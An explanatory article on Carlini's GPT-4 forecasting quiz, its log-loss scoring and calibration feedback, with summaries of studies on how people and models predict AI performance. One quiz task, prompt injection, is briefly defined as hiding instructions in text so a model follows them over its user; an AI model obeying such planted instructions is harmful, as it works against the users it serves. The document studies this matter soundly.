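# Nicholas Carlini's GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge and what it showed about prediction

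## What the quiz asked and how it scored the answers

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023) is an online quiz by Nicholas Carlini, an American computer security researcher. It presents a series of tasks, and for each one the player states the probability that GPT-4 will solve it. GPT-4 is a language model from the company OpenAI, meaning a program that writes text in response to the text it receives. The player's score depends on how the stated probabilities compare with what GPT-4 actually did.

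### Carlini, GPT-4 and the reason for the quiz

Carlini was working at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, when he made the quiz. He writes in *Career Update* (2025) that he joined Google Brain, which later merged into DeepMind, after finishing his doctorate in 2018, and that he is moving to the AI company Anthropic, initially for a year. His field is adversarial machine learning, the study of how to make AI systems fail or leak information. The biography on his website includes a 2018 paper in which he and two colleagues showed that most of a batch of newly proposed defences against such attacks did not work. It also includes a 2021 project that recovered hundreds of pieces of training data, some containing personal information, from GPT-2, an ancestor of GPT-4.

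OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to the retrospective *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), the model accepted images and text, produced text, and scored in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam. OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-4 sometimes made up facts, could take in only a limited amount of text at once, and did not learn from experience after its release. Anyone taking the quiz in August 2023 therefore had some public evidence about the model, although a bar exam result doesn't help much in predicting whether the model can play tic-tac-toe.

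Carlini made the quiz out of irritation with people who speak with great confidence about what language models can do, cannot do or could never do. In the introduction, he writes that his impression is that most of them "don't even know what current models can do". A year later, when he launched a survey about the future of AI, Carlini (2024) objected in *You should forecast the future of AI* that confident people also tend to be vague. They will claim that AI can never reason, but avoid claims about a particular game or exam because events could refute them. The quiz prevents this vagueness by setting specific tasks and requiring the player to commit to a number. Since GPT-4 already existed, nobody has to wait years for the outcome.

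### What a player sees

The first question is "What is the capital of France?", with the correct answer, Paris, shown below it. The player enters the probability that GPT-4 will get the question right, from 0 (no chance) to 1 (certain). The control starts at 0.5. After the player submits a forecast, the quiz shows GPT-4's result and moves on.

Players can see the correct answer, so their own knowledge of geography doesn't matter. They only have to predict whether GPT-4 will get it right, and there is hardly any doubt that it will. Players' average penalty on this question, which the results page mistakenly lists as "Capital of Paris", is the lowest of all the tasks.

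The next task, "Integration by parts", is named after the calculus method for integrating a product of two functions. Predicting the result takes more thought here. Textbooks contain many worked examples, and a large training set probably includes many of them. But the method takes several steps, and one wrong sign makes the answer wrong. The player has to weigh both considerations and give a single number.

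The complete list on the results page runs to 28 tasks, and it is a deliberately mixed bag:

- **Games and puzzles:** the best move in a chess position, the best move in tic-tac-toe, a whole game of tic-tac-toe, Wordle, crossword clues, a card deck puzzle and making words from letters.
- **Drawing:** the US flag and the word "hello", which appears in two separate tasks. GPT-4 could output only text, so any drawing had to consist of typed characters or of code that produces a picture.
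- **Code:** a JavaScript task and one involving a Python program in base-64, an encoding that turns data into an unreadable string of letters, digits and a few symbols.
- **Everyday arithmetic and facts:** a restaurant bill, travel across time zones, pancake ingredients, trivia and the populations of US states.
- **Language and security:** a poem about Turing, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text so that the model follows them instead of its user's.

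The variety of questions makes it hard to score well with only a general opinion of GPT-4. Someone who thinks the model is brilliant, or useless, could enter nearly the same number for all 28 questions, but would do well only if GPT-4 solved nearly all of them or nearly none.

Carlini does not explain, in the introduction or beside the capital-of-France question, what instructions GPT-4 received, whether he ran each task once or several times, or how he decided whether an answer was correct. These details hardly matter for naming a capital city, but they matter a good deal for drawing a flag, where one judge might insist on fifty stars and another might accept anything recognisable. The wording of the instructions also matters, because a language model can fail a task when asked for only the answer and solve it when asked to work step by step. On such tasks, the player is forecasting both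 Carlini's procedure and GPT-4's ability, and a bad forecast may reflect a wrong guess about either.

In a note he added some time after August 2023, Carlini warns that the questions concern GPT-4 "as it was immediately at launch" and that current models probably behave very differently. The outcomes are fixed, so someone who plays today and answers from experience with recent models will get some forecasts wrong. Their loss will be a poor measure of how well they understand current AI.

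### Log loss

The quiz scores each forecast by log loss. Write *p* for the probability that the player gave to GPT-4 solving the task, and ln for the natural logarithm. Then:

- if GPT-4 solved the task, loss = −ln(*p*)
- if GPT-4 did not solve it, loss = −ln(1 − *p*)

In both cases the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the player gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and a player who was certain and right would have a loss of −ln(1) = 0. The final score is the average loss over all tasks.

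A player who answers 0.5 has a loss of −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.693 whatever the outcome. Carlini uses this value, rounded to 0.69, as a baseline on the results page. Anyone can get it without reading the questions by leaving the control where it starts, at 0.5. A player whose average loss is above 0.69 would have done better by leaving the control there for every question.

The loss for a wrong answer grows slowly at first as the player's confidence rises, then very fast. It is 1.61 at 80% confidence and 4.61 at 99%. The largest loss on the results pages is 6.908, or −ln(0.001), and the smallest is 0.001, or −ln(0.999). These are the losses for giving the true outcome a probability of 0.001 and 0.999, so the quiz probably treats an answer of 0 as 0.001 and an answer of 1 as 0.999. Some limit of this kind is necessary because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and a single "certain" answer that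 turned out wrong would give the player an infinite average loss.

Even with the limit, a player who answers 0.001 or 0.999 on all 28 tasks must get at least 26 right to beat the baseline of answering 50-50 every time. Two misses give an average loss of 0.49, comfortably better than the baseline, but three give 0.74, which is worse.

Why use a logarithm at all? The simplest alternative would be a penalty equal to the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so that saying 0.8 costs 0.2 if GPT-4 succeeds and 0.8 if it fails. Under that rule exaggeration pays. Somebody who is right 80% of the time would expect a penalty of 0.32 by honestly saying 80%, and only 0.20 by claiming to be certain. Log loss removes this temptation. If a player is right with probability *a* and states a confidence of *q*, the expected loss is

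−*a* ln(*q*) − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *q*)

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives *a*/*q* = (1 − *a*)/(1 − *q*), and the only solution is *q* = *a*. The best thing to say is what one actually believes. For a player who is right 80% of the time, the numbers work out as follows:

| Stated confidence | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
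| 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.54 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 6.91 | 1.38 |

In the table, raising the stated confidence from 80% to 90% worsens this player's score very little, and lowering it from 80% to 60% worsens it only somewhat more. The score worsens most at the top of the scale. From about 96% upwards, the player does worse than the 50-50 baseline despite being right four times out of five.

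### Knowledge, calibration and the results page

At the end of the quiz, Carlini tells players he hopes they have learned something about the capabilities of language models and about their own calibration. He considers the two equally important. A person is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the claims they make with 80% confidence turn out to be true. Calibration is distinct from knowledge of GPT-4, but a player's log loss depends on both.

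A player can be calibrated while knowing almost nothing about the model. If GPT-4 solves half of the tasks, someone who always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has a loss of 0.69. The player in the table who is right 80% of the time but always claims 99% knows far more about the model, yet gets a worse score, 0.93. That score is worse entirely because of overconfidence, which means stating probabilities more extreme than one's record justifies.

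Knowledge also includes being able to tell easy calls from difficult ones. Imagine two calibrated players who are both right on 80% of tasks. One says 80% every time and has an expected loss of 0.50. The other can tell which calls are easy, so says 99% on half of the tasks and 61% on the rest, and is right at those rates. That player's expected loss is only 0.36.

The results page reports on both abilities. It opens with a written verdict on the player's calibration, which is "highly over-confident" on one surviving page and "wildly over-confident" on another that Carlini hosts. Both pages include a remark that the player would have scored better with less confidence and the same accuracy. A histogram then shows where the player falls among everyone else who has taken the quiz. Zero is perfect calibration, negative values mean overconfidence, and positive values mean underconfidence. The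 value appears to be the share of correct calls minus the average stated confidence, so a player who is right 60% of the time while claiming 85% would be at −0.25.

The quiz then shows the percentage of questions the player answered correctly (presumably those where the player leaned towards what happened), the average log loss, and the share of people who did better. Carlini also gives a letter grade on a curve, so it depends on how other players did, and next to it the grade the player would have earned with better calibration. He does not give a formula for the adjusted grade, but the table above shows the principle. A player who claims 99% confidence and is right 80% of the time can keep the same answers, lower the stated confidence to 80%, and reduce the expected loss from 0.93 to 0.50. The difference between the two grades shows how much overconfidence hurt the player's result, and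 any remaining gap between the adjusted grade and the top grade is mostly due to gaps in knowledge.

Two further charts show more directly how well the player understood GPT-4. One plots the probabilities the player gave to tasks GPT-4 solved, and the other plots those for tasks it did not solve. If the player understands the model, the probabilities should cluster near 1 in the first chart and near 0 in the second. If the charts look alike, the player could not tell the two groups of tasks apart, even if their average confidence was sensible. The page ends with a table of all 28 tasks, which lists the player's loss on each beside the average loss of other players.

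The calibration verdict is tentative because the quiz has only 28 questions. Someone who is right 80% of the time in the long run would expect about 22 correct answers, but luck commonly changes that by two in either direction, or around 7 percentage points. A player whose confidence exceeds accuracy by 5 points may therefore be perfectly calibrated and a little unlucky, though a gap of 30 points is much harder to explain by luck. Errors can also cancel out in the average, so a player who is overconfident about chess and underconfident about trivia might score exactly 0.

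## How players did, and what their scores can show

Two players' results pages survive as saved copies, one from March 2026 and one from July 2026. Each page has a table of the player's loss on each task. The overall averages, counts and percentages below were calculated from those two tables, not published by Carlini.

### Other players' losses

The 28 task averages on Carlini's July page have a mean loss of 1.40, about twice the 0.69 that a player gets by answering 50% every time. The March page gives the same mean, and no task's average differs by more than 0.03 between the two. On average, players did better than the 50-50 baseline on only two tasks, the capital of France and integration by parts. Their average loss was above 2 on four tasks.

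The last column of this table converts each loss into a probability. If every player had given the true outcome that probability, the average loss would have been the same.

| Task | Average loss of other players | Equivalent probability for what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 0.118 | 89% |
| Integration by parts | 0.558 | 57% |
| Turing poem | 0.719 | 49% |
| US flag drawing | 0.727 | 48% |
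| JavaScript removal | 2.074 | 13% |
| Drawing hello | 2.143 | 12% |
| Tic-tac-toe best move | 2.219 | 11% |
| ASCII hello | 2.394 | 9% |
| Mean of all 28 tasks | 1.40 | 25% |

These figures measure how wrong players were, but not in which direction. A loss of 2.394 on "ASCII hello" could mean that players expected GPT-4 to draw a word in typed characters and it failed, or that they expected it to fail and it succeeded. Carlini's table lists losses without GPT-4's results, so it can't show whether players generally overestimated or underestimated the model.

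The blog post *chatGPT 4o Leaves Ethan Mollick in the Dust* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, reports how GPT-4 did on two of Carlini's tic-tac-toe puzzles. In one, GPT-4 had to choose the best next move for O on a half-finished board. In the other, it had to write a complete web page, in working JavaScript, on which a person can play against a computer that never loses. GPT-4 wrote the web page on the first attempt. On the half-finished board, it chose the middle square of the top row, although X held both bottom corners and would win on the next turn unless O took the square between them.

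If GPT-4 also got the board wrong in Carlini's own run, the average loss of 2.219 means players were far too confident it would find the move. That is an easy mistake to make, since a child can see the blocking move and writing a program looks much harder. The web page is probably the task Carlini lists as "Tic-tac-toe game". Players were unsure about that task, and their average loss was only 0.834.

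### Two players and their verdicts

Here, "the bold player" means the player on the July page, and "the cautious player" means the one on the March page. Both did better than the average of 1.40, but would have done better still by leaving the control at 50% on every question.

| | Bold player | Cautious player |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.23 | 0.85 |
| Largest single loss | 6.908 | 2.313 |
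| Leaned towards what happened | 15 of 28 tasks | 14 of 28 tasks |
| Average stated confidence | 83% | 74% |
| Accuracy minus confidence | −0.29 | −0.24 |
| Verdict on the page | "highly over-confident" | "wildly over-confident" |

Three wrong answers account for 60% of the bold player's total loss. This player was as certain as the quiz allows on "Happy Birthday", the base-64 Python program and the US state populations, and lost 6.908 on each. The other 25 answers have an average loss of 0.55, which is better than the baseline. Anyone's average improves when their worst answers are removed, but the difference here shows how much a few confident mistakes can affect a log loss score. Two of the three tasks weren't especially hard for other players, whose average losses on them were 0.90 and 0.94.

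The cautious player made no error of that size. Their worst prediction was on the tic-tac-toe board, where they gave the true outcome a probability of about 10%. Their average of 0.85 is much better than the bold player's 1.23, yet Carlini's page shows them a harsher verdict and advises them to be "massively less confident", while it advises the bold player to be "significantly" less confident.

The simplest measure of overconfidence, the gap between accuracy and average confidence, doesn't explain this, because it puts the bold player further from zero. The page must use a different measure for its verdict, but Carlini doesn't give the formula.

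One difference between the players does fit the verdicts. Only the bold player was right more often when more confident. That player stated 99% or more on 14 tasks and was right on 11 of them, too few to justify such certainty, but was right on only 4 of the other 14. The cautious player was right half the time either way, on 5 of the 10 tasks where they stated 80% or more and on 9 of the other 18.

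This matters if the verdict depends on how far a player's answers should have moved towards 50%. Suppose each player moves all their answers the same fraction of the way there. The bold player does best by keeping a little over a third of the original distance, which turns 99.9% into about 68% and lowers the average loss from 1.23 to 0.66. The cautious player does best by keeping only a tenth, which turns 90% into 54% and lowers the loss from 0.85 to 0.69, practically the baseline. On this reading, the cautious player needs the bigger correction despite having the better score. This reading is a guess about Carlini's method, but it fits the remark on both pages that the player could have scored better with the same accuracy.

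Bad luck is a poor explanation for the cautious player's score. A calibrated person who stated the same probabilities would expect about 21 correct answers out of 28, give or take two. The cautious player got 14, roughly three standard deviations fewer. This conclusion assumes that the tasks are independent and are a fair sample of what GPT-4 could do. The second assumption is doubtful, for reasons that affect all players.

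### Whether the average means that people cannot predict GPT-4

Taken together, the players' answers were more extreme than their accuracy on these 28 tasks justified. A calibrated player expects a loss of at most 0.69, however little they know, so ignorance alone doesn't explain an average of 1.40, about twice that. The average only partly supports the conclusion that people have no idea what GPT-4 can do.

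It is much less clear how many players were responsible for the high mean loss. The loss on one answer can be as high as 6.908 but can't go below zero, so a minority of extreme errors raises the mean a lot. If 13% of all answers were wrong with the maximum confidence and the rest averaged 0.55, as the bold player's other answers did, the overall mean would be about 1.4. Most players might then have understood GPT-4 tolerably well, while some of them, or a small group of reckless players, lost heavily on answers they were certain about. But the mean would be the same if everyone did badly and gave the true outcome a probability of 25% on every task.

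The averages set a minimum for the share of answers that leaned the wrong way. A mean of 1.40 requires at least 11%, even if each of those answers received the maximum penalty. For "ASCII hello" the minimum is 27%. The true shares are surely higher, since not all wrong answers are maximally confident, but the averages don't show how much higher.

The cautious player's results suggest that the mean is a poor guide to how the typical player did. This player beat the other players' average on 24 of the 28 tasks while leaning the right way on only 14. Answering 50% to everything would have beaten that average on 26. Beating the average evidently takes little skill, and many players may have done it.

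Carlini designed the page to show what percentage of people did worse than if they had left every answer at 50%, but that percentage is blank in both saved copies. The player's own percentile and grade are also blank, and neither copy gives the number of players. The mean score was worse than the score for always answering 50%, but without the missing figures it would be wrong to claim that most people did worse.

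The players chose to take part, so people interested in language models are probably overrepresented. Carlini does not separate researchers from laypeople in the published averages, so we can't tell from them whether expertise helps. He also doesn't separate people who played in August 2023 from those who played two years later, after using better models, and that could matter. For example, the post with Mollick's passage also gives the correct blocking move for the same board, and its title credits the later model ChatGPT 4o. Someone who had watched a newer model solve such puzzles might well give the GPT-4 of March 2023 a 90% chance, and would lose 2.30 if it had failed.

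The quiz also had no prize, so some players may have dragged the control to one end because it was quicker and a little more fun than choosing between 70% and 75%. Log loss gives an honest answer the best expected score, but that is an incentive only for players who care about their score. Researchers running a controlled survey can identify participants and check whether they are paying attention, but neither is possible from Carlini's averages.

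### The choice of tasks

Below the results, Carlini invites players to send in questions that "reveal surprising capabilities or weaknesses in GPT-4" and says he might include them if he agrees. He doesn't say he chose the existing 28 questions by the same standard, but the invitation suggests what he considered a good question, and the two tic-tac-toe tasks look very much like a pair chosen to surprise.

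If Carlini did prefer surprises, some of the apparent overconfidence comes from how he selected the questions. Someone who is right about GPT-4 on 80% of everyday tasks and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated on those tasks, with an expected loss of 0.50. On a quiz where this person's expectation is wrong for half of the tasks, the same knowledge and stated confidence would give a loss of 0.92, and accuracy minus confidence would be −0.30. That loss is close to the cautious player's 0.85, and the gap is almost the same as the bold player's −0.29. Someone quite good at predicting GPT-4 in daily use could therefore score poorly on the quiz.

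More players wouldn't solve this problem, because everyone predicts the same 28 outcomes. Scores from a thousand players would measure precisely how well people do on these tasks, but would add hardly any information about how well they would do on others.

However, players could answer 50% on any question. The opening instructions warn them not to be overconfident, and the word "challenge" in the title hints that the questions may not be routine. A player who suspected trick questions could have moved their answers towards 50%, and one who didn't was assuming, without much basis, that there were none. The unusual tasks are a better excuse for not knowing what GPT-4 would do than for claiming 99.9% certainty about it.

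Players could also learn as they went, because they saw GPT-4's result after each forecast. A few early surprises should have persuaded them to hedge, but the average losses don't show that they did. If the table follows the order of play, as its first two entries do, the average loss was 1.45 on the twelve tasks after the two easy opening ones and 1.51 on the last fourteen. This is weak evidence, since the later tasks may have been harder and hedging may have prevented larger losses. The bold player's average loss fell from 1.52 in the first half to 0.95 in the second, while the cautious player's rose from 0.69 to 1.01. After a first loss of 6.908, on the seventh task, the bold player gave ten more answers with maximum certainty. Eight were right, and the other two each brought another loss of 6.908.

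The reply is somewhat convincing for players who gave extreme answers, and less so for those who gave moderate ones. If a player claimed near-certainty, was wrong, and then claimed it again, it is hard to blame the choice of tasks. But 28 tasks give players little to learn from when they range from chess to pancakes, because GPT-4's failure at one is weak evidence about how it will do on the next. A player who kept answering 75% when 55% would have been wiser may have been misled mostly by Carlini's selection of tasks.

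### Use in a university class

At least one teacher has used the quiz in a course. Smith (2025) scheduled it as a lab for 12 February 2025 in *HUM 230*, the syllabus for an introduction to digital humanities at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, but the session was cancelled and the class did the quiz later. Smith promises in the syllabus that the course will never require students to use AI, even to test what it can do. The quiz fits that rule because GPT-4's answers are already fixed and students only have to predict them.

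Smith asked the students to post their results with a couple of sentences about their strategy and whether the model had done better or worse than they predicted. One student wrote that they had been sceptical of AI but had still expected GPT-4 to do better than it did, particularly at mathematics. The student was most surprised that the model handled calculus better than simple arithmetic. Other players' average losses fit that account, at 0.558 on integration by parts and 1.809 on the restaurant bill. The student thought Carlini had been surprised as well, a further small hint that surprising results were part of the quiz's appeal. Another student found that GPT-4 performed about as expected and described adjusting their probabilities as the results came in.

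The first student also remembered GPT-4 getting the tic-tac-toe board right, which they said raised their hopes for the later tic-tac-toe task. In Mollick's passage, GPT-4 got the board wrong and the later task right. His version is more specific, since it includes the square GPT-4 chose, and a player could easily misremember one result among 28. GPT-4 may also have given different answers on different occasions. Either way, a couple of reflections from one class are anecdotes about how the quiz feels to play and can't show how well students in general predict a language model.

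## Studies of whether people can tell what a current model can do

Carlini's averages don't show who took the quiz or whether they overestimated or underestimated GPT-4. Researchers who recruit their own participants can find out both, and they can vary one factor at a time to see what changes people's estimates.

### What people infer from a single answer

For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) ran a survey on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Much as in the quiz, respondents read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. The survey added a second step, in which they saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Each respondent did this for 15 pairs of questions and received $2.50.

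The questions came from two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that researchers use to compare AI models. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), which covers academic and professional subjects, supplied 57 tasks, and BIG-Bench Hard, which is meant to be difficult for language models, supplied 22. The researchers collected 18,972 examples across the 79 tasks.

In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs, most pairs changed nobody's estimate. That is often sensible, since a correct answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of whether a model can do arithmetic. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to pick out pairs likely to change people's minds, and mostly asked about those. The full set of examples therefore contains far more changes of mind than a random sample would. BERT's predictions also suggest that people are more likely to revise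 their estimates after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%).

Respondents knew that the answers came from a language model, but the survey described hypothetical models and named none. Their first estimates therefore reflect what they expected of language models in general, and are weak evidence of how well they knew GPT-4. However, the survey records each person's estimate before and after they saw one piece of evidence. Carlini's quiz can't record such a change, because players never return to a question after seeing how GPT-4 did on another.

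### How a stronger model can do worse

People tend to give a model the work they believe it can do, and those beliefs may rest on a few answers. Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to illustrate how this can go wrong. An "arithmetic model" answers every arithmetic question correctly and gets everything else wrong. A "calculus model" answers every question about arithmetic and multivariable calculus correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn before multivariable calculus.

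Someone who tries the arithmetic model may soon see its limits and give it only arithmetic, which it gets right. Someone who tries the calculus model may decide that it is good at mathematics in general and give it all three subjects. If they ask the same number of questions in each, a third of its answers will be wrong. The calculus model is at least as good on every question, but it does worse on the questions people choose to give it.

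To look for this effect in eight real models, Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate what a typical respondent would believe after seeing one answer. They scored these beliefs by weighted accuracy, which rewards confidence in answers that turn out right and doubt about answers that turn out wrong. For a cautious user, who gives the model a question only when at least 99% sure of success, doubt about a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as confidence in a right one. Four of the eight models show the pattern:

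| Model | Log loss (lower is better) | Weighted accuracy, 50% threshold | Weighted accuracy, 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.788 | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.701 | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.668 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.588 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 has the best weighted accuracy of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at the 99% threshold, but the reversal is slight. At 99%, the score is almost the same as the average doubt about questions the model got wrong, so GPT-4 and Alpaca, a much smaller model, differ by only a percentage point or two of doubt. The beliefs are also estimates, which BERT made on a sample of 500 question pairs. The calculus example shows that a stronger model can do worse in this way, but these figures are only weak evidence that GPT-4 did.

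The log loss column uses the same penalty as Carlini's quiz. For predictions about GPT-4 it is 0.588, better than the 0.69 for answering 50% every time and far better than the quiz players' average of 1.40. Much of the gap with the quiz players probably comes from the method, because BERT's estimates are close to an average over many respondents and so leave out the near-certain answers that raise a quiz player's loss sharply when wrong. GPT-4 also gets most benchmark questions right, so mildly optimistic predictions score well. Even so, the comparison suggests that ordinary expectations about GPT-4, stated with moderate confidence, can beat answering 50% every time on ordinary test questions.

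### Judging a model as if it were a person

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether people predict other people better than they predict models. The test used 585 pairs of questions from two tasks, high school chemistry and simple logic puzzles. Respondents knew that each answer came from either a person or an AI system, but not which. Their estimates were more accurate when the answers came from people. When respondents were confident that an answer would be correct, people answered correctly more often than the models did, and when respondents expected a wrong answer, people were wrong more often. The test is too small to show how general the difference is.

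Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people misjudge AI because they assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems, and it solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person. How difficult people found a problem had no detectable relation to whether ChatGPT solved it. The researchers then paid 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person, with a reward for accuracy. Estimates for ChatGPT fell as the problems became harder for people, about half as steeply as estimates for a person did. Accurate estimates for ChatGPT would hardly have fallen at all.

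The same assumption would mislead quiz players on the tic-tac-toe board. It can also persist despite a lot of feedback. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign each of 60 problems to either a person or an AI, and showed them the result after each one. People succeeded on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both, so the best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones.

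At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The researchers varied the presentation between two groups of nearly 60 people, so the difference can be attributed to the presentation, which wouldn't be possible with an open quiz.

ChatGPT 3.5 is obsolete, so its success rates don't describe current models. People may also become less likely to judge AI by human standards as they learn more about it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) offers some evidence for this. Participants used an AI less after seeing it make more errors, but whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks mattered mainly to those who rarely read or watch anything about AI. That analysis was exploratory and needs to be repeated.

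*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how quickly people learn from such results. In the study, 240 people worked on grammar, travel planning and questions about images with a simulated AI, whose answers were scripted so that its true accuracy on each task was fixed. Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence justified under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. If one participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher than another's at the end of a task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

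Participants here went through 30 trials with one system, while respondents in the survey by Vafa and colleagues saw a single answer, which for most pairs of questions didn't change how they expected the model to do on the other question. This may explain the different results, since a general impression may build up over many answers even if hardly any one of them seems relevant to the next task. Scripted answers can't show how well people understand a real model, but they let the researchers calculate exactly how much each person should have changed their expectations.

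### Judging an answer that is already there

Quiz players see the correct answer and guess whether GPT-4 produced it, whereas people using a model in everyday life see its answer and guess whether it is correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied the everyday task in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, with 301 participants in the United States. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

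The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, the probability it assigned internally to its answer, which participants did not see. They used a measure called AUC, for "area under the curve". If one picks a correct and an incorrect answer at random, AUC is the chance that the correct one received the higher confidence. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The results for ordinary explanations, from the 122 participants who saw them, were:

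| Model and questions | Participants' AUC | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o (mini version), trivia | 0.592 | 0.781 |

Participants did only slightly better than guessing, and on the multiple-choice questions they were overconfident in the models. One reason is that they knew little about the subjects. When they rejected a model's multiple-choice answer and chose another, their choice was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. They had to judge mostly by the model's explanation, and long explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting errors.

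As with the quiz, the choice of questions may explain some of the overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM2 only 50%. The low AUC is harder to explain this way, because AUC measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how many of each there are.

The wording of the explanations caused part of the problem. In a further experiment, the researchers varied whether the explanations used "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". When they analysed only the cases in which this wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

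The three models are old, but newer evidence on how well models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones is similar. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on factual questions and puts the usual AUC of models' confidence at 0.70 to 0.85.

### Models that predict their own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to forecast their own performance, much as Carlini's quiz asked people to forecast GPT-4's. Before attempting each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, a model had to state the probability that it would succeed. The researchers switched off hidden step-by-step reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its prediction.

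Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could do. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models were improving. These results give a much firmer measure of overconfidence than 28 quiz questions can, because they cover 1,140 tasks and report whether the errors were overestimates or underestimates.

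Barkan and colleagues tested whether models could learn from failure, as quiz players had the chance to. They offered each model a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose tasks that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but hardly any better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and roughly broke even. All the models still predicted success more than half the time, even when they could see their earlier failures.

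The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through longer programming jobs. The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old, so the results may not hold for the best current models.

People can sometimes judge a model's chances of being right better than the model can. *SciPredict* (2026) tested language models on predicting the results of scientific experiments. The models were right more often on questions that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible to predict, but the models' own stated confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. In Dreyfuss and Raux's study, by contrast, how hard people found a mathematics problem did not predict whether ChatGPT 3.5 could solve it. Whether human difficulty is a good guide seems to depend on the kind of task, and a forecaster can't tell which kind a task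 is without some record of results.

### Beliefs about how much AI helps

Some studies from 2026 measure how useful people think AI is, rather than whether they can predict if its answers will be right. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task, and they overestimated the saving on both easy and difficult tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected to use AI on 33% of a set of tasks, but people given the choice used it on 47%, without clearly saving time. An online quiz about fixed answers can't reveal these errors, because measuring them requires timing people as they work with and without AI.

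Those results are a reason for care with surveys that rely on self-reports. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 26% of US adults who use AI at work say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of staff at Anthropic. The staff may do work that suits AI better, be more skilled at using it, or overestimate the savings more. Without timings, we can't distinguish these explanations.

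### Experts in biology

Expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee good predictions about AI in that subject. In the winter of 2024–25, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) reports that the median respondent expected this only after 2030.

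According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model could match the top team by April 2025. That was within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than the experts had forecast, which suggests that many of them didn't realise how close the models already were. It isn't quite evidence that they misjudged the models available when they answered, because they were predicting a future result. Since the institute chose its participants, it could attribute the error to specialists, which is impossible with Carlini's anonymous averages.

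A later survey found an error in the opposite direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict a trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. Some novices had only the internet, and others also had language models from mid-2025. The forecasters had to say what share of each group would complete three laboratory tasks:

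| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

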